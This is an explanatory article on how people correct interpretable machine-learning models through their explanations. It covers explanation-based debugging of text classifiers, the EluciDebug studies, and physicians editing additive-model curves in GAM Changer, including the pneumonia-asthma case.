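# Correcting Interpretable Machine-Learning Models by Hand in Response to Their Explanations

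## What does it mean to correct a model through its explanation?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to make predictions. Some models can show the reasons for a prediction. Correcting a model through its explanation means changing those reasons to change the model's future predictions. For instance, an office worker might notice that her email program files messages by sender and tell it to file them by topic instead.

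Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed fifteen studies of this practice in natural language processing (NLP), where models handle text. They describe a three-step loop in which a person receives an explanation of the model, the person inspects it and gives feedback, and the feedback is used to update the model. The loop can run once or many times. The person may be the model's developer, a specialist the developers consult, such as a doctor, or the end user of a finished product.

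Correcting a model through its explanation combines two fields that were long separate. Research on explainable AI showed people a model's reasons but left them "passive observers" of the system, as *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) puts it. Research on interactive machine learning let people correct models, mostly without showing them the models' reasons.

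### An email sorter and its mistake

Take an email program with a hockey folder and a baseball folder. Its owner has filed a few hundred messages by hand, and a model has learned from them how to file new ones. Each input property that the model uses is a *feature*; here the features are the words of a message and the name of its sender. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that fixes how strongly it counts and for which folder. Suppose that positive weights favour hockey and negative weights favour baseball:

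| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| "puck" | +2.0 |
| sender is Dave | +1.8 |
| "goalie" | +1.5 |
| "pitcher" | −1.5 |
| "inning" | −2.0 |

The model adds up the weights of the features that are present:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where w is a feature's weight and x is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it does not. A score above zero sends the message to hockey, a score below zero to baseball.

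Now Dave writes that the pitcher looked tired last night. "Pitcher" contributes −1.5 and Dave's name +1.8, so the total is +0.3 and the message goes into the hockey folder. His name counts toward hockey because he sent forty of the hockey messages in the archive and none of the baseball ones. It is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it matches the right answer in the training data but will stop doing so in use, in this case when Dave starts writing about baseball.

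The owner opens the explanation, sees the two contributions, and sets the weight on Dave's name to zero. The score drops to −1.5, so the message moves to baseball. The model will classify Dave's later messages using only their words.

The owner needs fresh messages to find out whether the sorter is now better. Practitioners usually split their examples into three parts. They use the *training data* to set the weights and the *development data* for tuning, such as deciding how many words the model should use. They keep the *test data* out of both steps, and use these *held-out data* to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. An owner who adjusts weights by hand while watching the score on a batch of messages is also tuning the model on that batch, and can no longer use it as a test.

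Held-out data are the usual guard against *overfitting*, where a model fits accidents of its training examples and does worse on everything else. If a single hockey message contains the typing error "hocky tonigth", an overfitted model may put a large weight on "tonigth", and testing will show that the weight is useless. Testing may not reveal a problem with Dave's name, because if the test messages come from the same archive, Dave writes only about hockey in them too. Teso and colleagues describe the same problem in image models that rely on a watermark, where accuracy looks high until the watermark is gone and standard evaluation does not easily reveal the fault. The main argument for looking at explanations is that held-out data can miss such faults.

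Many of the studies report results as an *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. Suppose the test data hold 50 hockey and 50 baseball messages. The sorter puts 40 messages in the hockey folder, and 30 of them belong there. Its precision is 30/40 = 0.75, the share of its hockey filings that are right. Its recall is 30/50 = 0.60, the share of the real hockey messages that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

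F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. A sorter that correctly filed one message under hockey and no others would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. Their ordinary average is 0.51, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.04.

### Reading the model and answering it

The sorter is an *interpretable model* because a person can read its parameters, which are a list of weights, and understand what each one does. An *opaque model* has parameters that are too many, too entangled or too hidden for a person to understand in this way. A large neural network that filed the same messages might spread the influence of Dave's name over millions of parameters, none of which stands for Dave.

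A *local explanation* gives the reasons for one prediction, like the two contributions to Dave's message. A *global explanation*, such as the sorter's table of weights, describes how the model works on all inputs. Both can be read directly from the model. For an opaque model, a separate method has to construct a *post-hoc explanation*, for example by deleting words from the message one at a time and recording how the prediction changes. Such an explanation may not match what the model does, so a person who corrects it may be correcting the wrong thing.

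Both local and global explanations have drawbacks when the aim is to repair a model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that a person working from local explanations may have to inspect many of them, while a global explanation of a complex model tends to be too coarse to show the smaller bugs. Most of the studies they reviewed used local explanations.

People can correct a model in two ways. *Instance feedback* gives the right answer for one example, as when the owner drags Dave's message into the baseball folder. *Feature feedback* specifies how a feature should count, or that it should not count at all. Once the message is moved, the archive holds forty hockey messages from Dave and one about baseball. His name still strongly predicts hockey in that data, and retraining may make part of the correction by changing how much "tired" or "night" counts instead. The owner knows what went wrong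 but can't convey it by moving the message. Teso and colleagues draw the same contrast with a program that files a colleague's message about baseball as work. A user who relabels it as personal has no direct control over which inputs the program will use next time.

### Three routes into the model

Once the owner has said that Dave's name should not count, a technique has to update the model to reflect this. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort such techniques into three groups.

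**Changing the parameters.** The owner overwrites +1.8 with 0. This *direct edit* takes effect immediately because it needs no retraining. It requires an interpretable model whose explanation shows the parameters themselves, as in EluciDebug, a 2015 email classifier whose users adjusted bars representing word weights. The change can also be indirect. In a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020), when a person said that a word supported one class, the system raised the word's weight by 20% for that class and cut it by 20% for the other. The results were good, but the two reviewers say that nobody knows whether 20% is the best figure, or why it should be. They also warn that an edit made with one message in mind applies to every message, and recommend that the program immediately recompute its predictions and performance figures and let the person undo the change.

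One way to correct the model is to change its training data. The owner's program deletes Dave's name from every message in the archive and trains the model again. It could also add copies of baseball messages that name Dave as the sender, until his name is equally common in baseball and hockey messages and no longer helps predict the sport. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers post-hoc explanations of ten predictions by a text classifier and asked which words should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this for three rounds, and the classifier generalised better after each. Because only the data change, this method can be used with any model, however opaque.

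**Changing the training process.** Here the data stay as they are and the learning procedure takes the feedback into account. Training normally looks for the weights that make the error on the training data as small as possible. The program can add a penalty for using the sender's name:

total loss = error on the training data + λ × (weight on Dave's name)²

A larger λ pushes that weight closer to zero, but strong evidence in the data can still override the owner's correction if λ is small. Other methods of this kind switch off the parts of a neural network that people judged irrelevant and train the rest, or use the person's chosen words as a second classifier alongside the model.

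Of the fifteen studies in the review, eleven changed the training data, four changed the parameters and four changed the training process (some did two of these). All four that changed parameters used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each word occurs in each folder and combines the counts as if words occurred independently. Within the review's scope, nobody had changed the parameters of a neural network by hand in response to an explanation. As of 2021, nobody had tested which technique suits which task or type of model.

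### From the advice taker to explained classifiers

Researchers have wanted to improve programs by telling them things since the early days of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, presented the idea at a conference in Teddington, England, which a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates to November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed an "advice taker" that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. In the paper's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. From the facts that his car is at home and that one can drive within the county, the program deduces that he should walk to the car. McCarthy expected the program to be "improvable merely by making statements to it", which would require little or no knowledge of how it worked inside.

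McCarthy had not yet programmed his design, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in the discussion that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. McCarthy's reason for choosing sentences has lasted better than the design. He considered representing behaviour in "nerve nets", the ancestors of today's neural networks, but objected that small, interesting changes in behaviour do not correspond to simple changes in the net. The owner of the email sorter has the same difficulty when the sorter is a neural network, because the short instruction "ignore who sent it" requires a very complicated change to the parameters. LIMEADE, a much later method for correcting opaque models, uses McCarthy's term "advice".

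For decades, people who knew a subject could change a model learned from examples only by going through a machine-learning specialist. The term "interactive machine learning" describes the attempt to let them work on the model directly. In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) let people build classifiers by hand in a two-dimensional visual display, without a learning algorithm. Users who were not experts in the subject often did well when a few attributes were enough for good predictions, but standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted.

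*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) brought that phrase into research on human-computer interaction. It described Crayons, a system that trained a model to tell one part of an image from another, such as a hand from its background. The user painted a few strokes on each part, looked at the model's attempt, and painted more where it was wrong. A usable skin detector took a few rounds. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) identifies three properties of such systems: updates come quickly, each concerns one aspect of the model, and each is small. Crayons took only instance feedback, though. Users saw which pixels the model got wrong but not why. This was deliberate, because Fails and Olsen wanted designers to be able to use the system without knowing anything about the features.

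In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues at Oregon State University showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier with explanations of its predictions and let them write whatever corrections they liked. According to Amershi and colleagues, they collected about 500 pieces of feedback. Participants proposed other features, changed the importance of existing ones, and altered how the program extracted information from the text. A system that accepts only labels could use very little of this feedback.

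The following year the group built a working version, an email program that Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tested in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*. The program listed the ten words that had most influenced each filing decision, and users could add words, remove them or make them count for more. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) gave the approach its name.

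### Control, satisfaction and accuracy

The 2008 experiment also shows that people can change a model without improving it. Stumpf and colleagues recruited 43 students, none of them from computer science, and obtained usable logs from 30. The model started with 50 filed messages. Each participant had 40 minutes to correct it on 50 more, and the researchers then tested it on 1,051 others. For 60% of the participants, the model with their word feedback was more accurate than a baseline trained on the original owners' filing. The best case gained 54% and the worst lost 46%. Some of the advice was probably bad, because the participants were sorting strangers' mail and their own filing agreed with the original owners' only 64.2% of the time.

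*Control* means that a person can change the model in the way they intend. Editing an interpretable model directly almost guarantees this, because a weight that the owner sets to zero is zero. Retraining gives a weaker guarantee, since a sorter retrained without Dave's name may use the phone number in his signature instead.

*Satisfaction* means that people like being able to make changes, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Amershi and colleagues report that when the film site MovieLens let users answer a recommendation with requests such as "less violent", 89% of the participants in a 2011 study said they liked the feature. That figure doesn't measure how well the site predicted anyone's taste. People's expectations don't measure how well a model predicts either, since Smith-Renner and colleagues found that some participants expected their model to improve after a session in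 which they had given it no feedback.

*Accuracy* means that the changed model predicts better on held-out data, which can be measured without a questionnaire or even a human participant. In four of the fifteen studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, a program generated the corrections from known right answers. Such a simulation can show how much a model gains from error-free feedback, but real users make mistakes, lose patience and get interrupted.

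## How do people correct a text classifier by changing its word weights?

People can correct a text classifier by adding words for it to use, removing words, or changing how much a word counts. Between 2007 and 2015, researchers at Oregon State University and their collaborators built a series of prototypes that let people with no background in machine learning make these changes. The most complete was EluciDebug, the 2015 email classifier with adjustable bars. By then the group had learned from its earlier prototypes that people readily make such corrections, and that the corrections often make the classifier worse.

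### Prototypes from 2009 to 2011

Participants in the group's 2007 study had written their corrections on paper, so no program had yet used them. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) sorted this feedback by type and then tested how some of it affected a real classifier. The 13 participants, none of them computer scientists, had corrected how messages were filed from the mailbox of an employee of Enron, an American energy company. Of their 331 criticisms and suggestions, 53% concerned which words the program should use and 12% concerned how much a word should count. A list of weights for single words can represent both of these kinds of feedback, but not the 5% that asked the program to treat several words as a unit, such as a first and last name, or the 4% that asked it to use relations between messages, for example by filing a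 reply with the message it answered.

The participants overruled the program on 28% of the messages. Judged by the mailbox owner's filing, they were right on 22% of the messages and wrong on 6%, so a program that learned from them would learn some mistakes too.

The researchers next fed the comments about words into a naive Bayes classifier and tested it on 371 other messages from two of the folders, Personal and Enron News. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the folders each participant had chosen, without the reasons.

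Their first method turned the feedback into constraints. If a participant removed a word or marked it down, the program deleted that word from the model. If a participant marked a word up, the program required the word to count toward the chosen folder and to predict that folder at least as well as the ten best words the participant did not pick. With feedback on highlighted keywords, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average. It rose from 44% to 79% for one participant and dropped from 65% to 29% for another. According to the individual results, accuracy fell for nine of the 13 participants, although the paper's text gives the number as ten.

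Stumpf and colleagues found several causes. Participants often picked obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for Enron News. Some picked too few words to change any decision. In other cases, the constraints forced the classifier's remaining parameters to take poor values.

The second method, user co-training, treated the participant as another classifier. The program kept a list of the participant's words for each folder. To score an unsorted message for a folder, it counted how many of the listed words the message contained and multiplied the count by the naive Bayes classifier's confidence. It then added the ten messages with the clearest winning folder to the training data. With keyword feedback, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 participants and fell for two. When participants instead gave feedback on explanations that showed a similar message from the training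 data, accuracy rose for seven and fell for five.

The average score for keyword feedback rose from 64% to 77%. That is barely better than the 76% a program would have scored by putting every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged.

In 2010, Kulesza and colleagues built AutoCoder, a prototype that gave people more to change. It helped with coding, a social science task in which a researcher labels each segment of an interview transcript by what is happening in it. A user could highlight words, phrases or punctuation as the reason for a label, or combine words from neighbouring segments. The program added each reason to the model as a new feature with a high weight. Users could also delete any of the program's own reasons.

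The researchers built four versions of the program, and each of the 74 participants used two. All four showed the program's reasons and accepted corrections. One gave more detail about the model's logic, such as which absent words had influenced a label. Another gave more detail about its output, such as a pie chart of its confidence in each possible label. A third added both, and the fourth added neither. As a baseline, the researchers trained a classifier on the participants' labels but not their reasons.

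Only the participants who saw extra information about output alone improved on the baseline. Their F1 scores rose by 18% on average, with results ranging from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. The other three versions produced no significant change, and many of the corrections people made with them made the classifier worse. The version that showed everything did worse than the one that added only output information, possibly because the clutter led people to make bad corrections.

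The next prototype, described in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), showed users the word weights and let them change them directly. Every word had a bar on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Required". Dragging the bar changed the probability that the word would appear in a given folder's messages, and the program immediately recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox. The researchers had considered using co-training again but rejected it because it blended the weight a user asked for with the classifier's own, and a program that seemed to "disobey" had frustrated users of an earlier prototype.

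The researchers watched 11 pairs of students sort Enron messages for 40 minutes while talking to each other. The messages contained about 6,000 different words, and the hardest part was finding the right bar to adjust. On average, a pair filed 16 messages and ran into 29 obstacles. In 40% of these, the pair did not know which word or message to work on. Another 28% were about how a change affected other messages, such as why a prediction had flipped or had failed to. Only 12% were about how to use the bars. When participants wanted more information, they most often wanted concrete advice about which weights to change and by how much.

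Some pairs made sensible changes, but the predictions got worse. The classifier tended to assign the rest of the inbox to whichever folder held the most filed messages, so people who worked on one folder at a time could suddenly find dozens of unrelated messages assigned to it. The classifier had few examples from the smaller folders and had overfitted to them. Adjusting a word's weight to suit one message in a small folder could increase the overfitting, and the classifier then assigned even more of the other messages to the largest folder.

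Kulesza and colleagues did not count how often this happened or measure accuracy, because the participants were sorting strangers' mail and had no reliable right answers. Participants rated their own success at a median of three out of five. The study is therefore good evidence about what people find difficult, but it cannot show how often direct control of the weights improves a classifier.

### How EluciDebug turns a dragged bar into a probability

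Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, designed EluciDebug around these difficulties. It looks like an email program that sorts messages into two folders. Its model is multinomial naive Bayes, which calculates the probability that a message d belongs to a class c, here a folder:

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

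Pr(c) is the share of the training messages that are in the folder. Pr(d) is the same for both folders, so it does not affect which one wins. Pr(d | c) is the probability of seeing this message's words in that folder, and the model gets it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words:

Pr(d | c) = Pr(w₁ | c)^f₁ × Pr(w₂ | c)^f₂ × …

where f is the number of times a word occurs in the message. "Multinomial" here means that a repeated word counts each time.

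The user's corrections enter through the formula for a single word's probability:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and ΣF is the total for all the words the model uses. The smoothing term p is the number of invented occurrences the model adds to the real ones, usually 1 for each word. Without it, a word that had never appeared in a baseball message would have a baseball probability of zero. The whole product would then be zero, so a single such word would rule out the baseball folder whatever else the message contained.

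Suppose the model uses 10 words and has counted 40 word occurrences in each folder. "Goalie" appeared twice in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. With p = 1 for every word, the probability of "goalie" is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 3/50 in hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 1/50 in baseball, so the word is three times as likely in a hockey message.

The user thinks "goalie" should count for more and drags its hockey bar upwards, which raises p from 1 to 11. This has the same effect as ten more occurrences of "goalie" in hockey messages. The probability becomes (11 + 2) / (20 + 40) = 13/60, almost 11 times the probability for baseball.

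The ten invented occurrences also enlarge the denominator for every other hockey word, from 50 to 60. Each of those words keeps its own count, so its hockey probability falls by a sixth. "Player", for instance, might have appeared five times in each folder and told the model nothing. After the correction it counts slightly toward baseball:

| Word | Hockey probability | Baseball probability | Weight |
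|---|---|---|---|
| "goalie", before | 3/50 | 1/50 | +1.10 |
| "goalie", after | 13/60 | 1/50 | +2.38 |
| "player", before | 6/50 | 6/50 | 0 |
| "player", after | 6/60 | 6/50 | −0.18 |

Each weight in the last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the hockey probability to the baseball probability. Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, so these weights add up like those of the email sorter. Positive weights favour hockey.

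The table also shows that dragging one bar changes more than one weight. A message that contains "goalie" once gains 1.28 toward hockey, but loses 0.18 for each occurrence of another word in the model. If it has eight such occurrences, the model gives hockey a lower probability than before the correction.

The correction would also fade if p stayed at 11. Suppose the user keeps labelling messages until the hockey folder has ten times as many word occurrences, with 20 of "goalie" among 400. The probability of "goalie" would drop to (11 + 20) / (20 + 400) = 31/420, or about 0.07, close to the 0.05 given by the real counts alone. EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating p whenever the counts change, so the user's opinion keeps the same share of the influence however many labels follow. It keeps the ratio of p to F constant for the word, and the ratio of Σp to ΣF constant for the folder. In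 the example, p grows to 110 and Σp to 200, and the probability remains (110 + 20) / (200 + 400) = 13/60.

### The design principles

Kulesza and colleagues set out seven principles for programs of this kind, three about explaining the model and four about correcting it. An explanation should be sound, meaning that it does not describe the model as simpler than it is. Their earlier research found that people who understood a system better were also better at controlling it, and that people distrusted the least sound explanations. An explanation should also be complete, leaving out nothing important that the model uses, because people in an earlier study understood a system most accurately when they saw the most complete explanations.

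The third principle is not to overwhelm people. They need to understand an explanation and keep paying attention to it, which is difficult with 6,000 bars. A designer could show only the most important words, but the explanation would then be incomplete.

EluciDebug avoids this conflict by simplifying the model. At first the model uses only ten words, so EluciDebug can show all of them. These are the words with the highest *information gain*, a measure of how much knowing whether a message contains a word helps predict the message's folder. In the researchers' preliminary tests, F1 was no better with 50 words than with ten.

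One panel explains the prediction for the selected message. It sizes each word in the message by how strongly the word favours one folder, and it includes a bar chart of how many messages each folder holds. A second panel lists every word in the model with its bars. Users can add words, remove words and drag the bars there. As they type a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, which helps them notice when a promising word is too rare to be useful.

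The first principle about correction is that explanations should be actionable. People tend to ignore an explanation when they see no benefit in reading it, and an explanation panel they can edit directly gives them a reason to look. Corrections should also be reversible, since users may make the predictions worse. EluciDebug offers unlimited undo, which is meant to encourage people to experiment.

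The program should always honour the user's feedback. Recalculating p helps it do this. The researchers cite a study of learning thermostats whose owners stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to ignore it. The program should also show the effect of every small change, because people learn how a model works over many interactions and may give up if nothing seems to happen. EluciDebug marks each rise or fall in its confidence with an arrow, and puts a grey background behind any message whose predicted folder has just changed.

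### What happened when people used it

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people who had at most introductory programming experience. The messages came from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. Each folder started with five messages, and another 1,185 were waiting to be sorted. Participants had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or word editing and could only label messages.

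On average, each person in the EluciDebug group added 34.5 words to the model, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. The removed words included an average of 7.4 of the ten that the program had chosen at the start. People in this group labelled 47 messages on average, while those in the control group labelled 182.

The EluciDebug group's final classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the control group. EluciDebug users also raised F1 by about twice as much per action (0.34 percentage points against 0.16). This per-action average tends to favour the group that did less, because the first few labels usually improve a classifier more than later ones. However, the researchers also compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, and the control group was never ahead. They do not state which messages they used to calculate F1, so the scores may not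 be based only on held-out data.

The researchers also tested the participants' *mental models*, which are people's ideas of how a system works that they use to predict what it will do. They gave everyone three short training messages about swimming and tennis, followed by 12 new messages, and asked which topic the classifier would choose for each and why. They gave points only for the reasons. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24, and the control group averaged 10.4.

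Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to a topic, which had appeared in the training messages by chance. The EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the control group scored 2.8. Both groups did well on obvious words. Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder also affects the prediction. EluciDebug displays this, but most people in both groups got every question about it wrong.

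Only the EluciDebug group had a chart of important words to consult during the test, so part of their higher score may reflect reading the chart rather than knowledge gained during the task. People with higher scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and was calculated across both groups. Using EluciDebug could have raised both test scores and classifier quality without one causing the other.

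People liked the version with explanations somewhat more, rating its helpfulness at 4.8 out of 6 and the control version's at 4.3. The researchers found no evidence that using the version with explanations felt like more work.

### Why plain labelling won when the model used every word

The classifiers in that comparison used short word lists. After the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues retrained them using every word in the messages each participant had labelled. This time the control group's classifiers scored higher, with an average F1 of 0.94 against 0.87.

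The control group's labels were the same in both analyses, so the rise from 0.77 to 0.94 came from lifting the limit on words. During the experiment, their program had reselected ten words after each label and ignored all others. If a participant labeled a message full of useful hockey terms, the model would use hardly any of them. The preliminary tests had stopped at 50 words and did not show that a short list would lower the score so much.

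The EluciDebug group got around the limit. After they added and removed words, their models used about 36 words on average, and they could choose those words using what they already knew about the two sports. Someone who follows hockey knows that "goalie" belongs in the model before seeing any labelled messages. This explains how they reached 0.85 with a quarter as many labels.

They gained little from the larger vocabulary because they had each labelled only 47 messages. The second analysis also discarded all their word edits and trained the classifiers on their labels alone. It therefore compared 182 labels with 47, and it does not show what the edits would have added to a model that used every word.

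In the EluciDebug study, people's hand edits appear to have largely made up for the classifier's short word list, which was kept short so that people could read and edit it. The classifier whose words they had chosen and weighted by hand scored 0.85, while a plain classifier trained on the same 47 labels with all the words available scored 0.87. The explanations may also have helped people choose better messages to label, since the EluciDebug group's classifiers were at least as good as the control group's for the same amount of feedback.

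The editing tools also seem to have drawn people away from labelling. Three EluciDebug users labelled no messages, whereas everyone in the control group labelled at least 56. Labelling took little effort in this experiment, since the control group labelled about one message every ten seconds and had more than a thousand to choose from. The researchers concluded that a mixture of labels and word edits may work best where labelling is quick, and that a program offering both may need to remind people that labels are useful.

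Word editing has a clearer advantage when there are few messages to label. Someone who creates a folder for a new project has no messages to put in it on the first day, but can already name the project, the client and the people involved. Kulesza and colleagues suggest using word feedback to start such a classifier. Participants in their study began with ten labelled messages rather than none, and the participants' classifiers improved quickly within the first ten actions.

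## How do experts edit the curves of an additive model?

Experts edit an additive model by redrawing its curves, each of which turns the value of one feature into a contribution to the prediction. EluciDebug's users adjusted a single weight for each word in each folder. A single weight is enough for a word but not for a measurement such as body temperature, because it makes every extra degree add the same amount of risk. A curve can show that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous.

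### From weights to curves

A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the model's prediction, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is a probability. Each f is a *shape function*, the curve for one feature, and β₀ is a constant that is the same for everyone. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a probability p, this is usually the *log-odds*:

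g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 10% to −2.2 and 90% to +2.2. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is a list of weights like the email sorter's.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used an extension called GA2M, which adds terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum lets the effect of one feature depend on another. In one model of deaths from pneumonia, the term for age and cancer was highest for the youngest cancer patients, while for patients without cancer it rose with age. The training program first fits the best model it can without pairs. It then ranks the possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the top few. The pneumonia model used 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

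Much of the later work uses the *explainable boosting machine*, a GA2M in the open-source library InterpretML. It builds each curve from many small decision trees, cycling through the features one at a time. The curves look like staircases because the program divides each feature's range into bins and gives each bin its own score.

Each curve depends on only one feature, so a person can draw and read it separately from the others. The graph shows the feature's value along the bottom and its contribution up the side. A pair term can be drawn as a heat map, where colour shows the contribution.

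A person can also change each curve alone, because the model only adds the contributions together. Raising the age curve by 0.2 at age 80 adds exactly 0.2 to the score of every 80-year-old and leaves the other curves unchanged. In EluciDebug, by contrast, raising one word's bar lowered the probabilities of all the other words in the folder. A feature that also belongs to a pair affects the score through more than its own curve, so an editor who wanted to remove all influence of age from the pneumonia model would have to change the age curve and every heat map that includes age.

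The training program also shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, and adjusts β₀ to compensate. A contribution above zero therefore means more risk than average, and a person can delete a curve without changing the average score.

A readable curve can still be wrong. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) cautions that an expert's knowledge of the subject may not justify what an explainable boosting machine has learned.

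### The asthma term in the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

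Another system in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, this was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

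The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not see what else might need repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression for use on patients because anyone could find and change the weight on asthma.

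Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It scored an AUC of 0.858 on held-out patients, against 0.846 for random forests (a combination of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The gaps are small, but using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these records.

The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers risk. This time the researchers could see this effect on a graph, and they proposed either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They found two more suspicious terms, which lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain. These patients may also have received earlier or more aggressive care, and the researchers wanted to investigate before editing those terms.

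Other odd shapes came from how hospitals kept their records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently considered those rates normal and entered them as zero.

The arithmetic of an edit is short. Suppose that a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 10%, and that the asthma term contributes −0.6 to her score. Both numbers are invented. Deleting the term adds 0.6:

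before: ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20

after: −2.20 + 0.60 = −1.60

new risk: 1 / (1 + e^1.60) = 0.17

Her predicted risk rises from 10% to about 17%. The same edit multiplies the predicted odds of death by 1.82 for every patient with asthma, but the change in percentage points depends on the patient's original risk. A risk of 1% becomes 1.8%, and a risk of 50% becomes 65%.

Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as neutral, although Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk outside hospital. How far above zero the term should be cannot be estimated from the records, because most of these patients received intensive care. The edit also does not change the other curves, including those of features that often accompany asthma and may capture part of the same effect.

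### GAM Changer

Caruana and colleagues showed that a person could edit such a model, but this required programming. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presented a prototype of an editor that runs in a web browser. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) described the finished tool and its first users. Both papers' teams included machine-learning researchers and two physicians from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York.

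The main view shows one feature's curve. The user draws a box around part of it and chooses an operation:

| Operation | Effect on the selected part of the curve |
|---|---|
| Move | Drags the scores up or down |
| Interpolate | Replaces the scores with a straight line or even steps between the two ends |
| Make monotone | Makes the scores only rise, or only fall, with as little change as possible |
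| Align | Gives every bin the score of the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin or the average |
| Delete | Sets the scores to zero |

The monotone operation uses *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction, weighting each bin by its number of patients. Suppose four neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two middle bins hold 30 and 10 patients. To remove the drop from 0.5 to 0.3, the program gives both middle bins their weighted average, (30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.45. The outer bins keep their scores. Interpolation would have produced 0.2, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.6, which changes the score of the larger middle bin much more.

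A performance panel recalculates accuracy, AUC and the counts of right and wrong predictions after each edit. It can calculate these for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. The narrower views matter because an edit to a few bins hardly affects the overall figures.

Another panel describes the patients an edit would affect. For each feature, it compares the distribution of the selected patients across the bins with that of all the training patients, and lists the features with the largest differences first. An editor who selects the oldest patients will see that most are women, and can consider whether the edit treats women fairly.

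The history panel saves every edit with a time and a note explaining it. Users can undo edits, return to earlier versions and compare them. They must review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

### What physicians and data scientists changed

Both medical trials of GAM Changer involved only members of the research team. In one, a physician had trained a model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician then edited the model, and three other researchers discussed the edits over a video call.

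The temperature curve showed a peak in risk at about 96°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The physician worried that this dip would make children in this range look healthier than they were, and flattened it. Between about 104 and 105.5°F, the curve had several smaller dips. The physician feared that a child whose temperature fell in one of them might die because the model raised no alarm, and edited the curve so that it only rose in this range.

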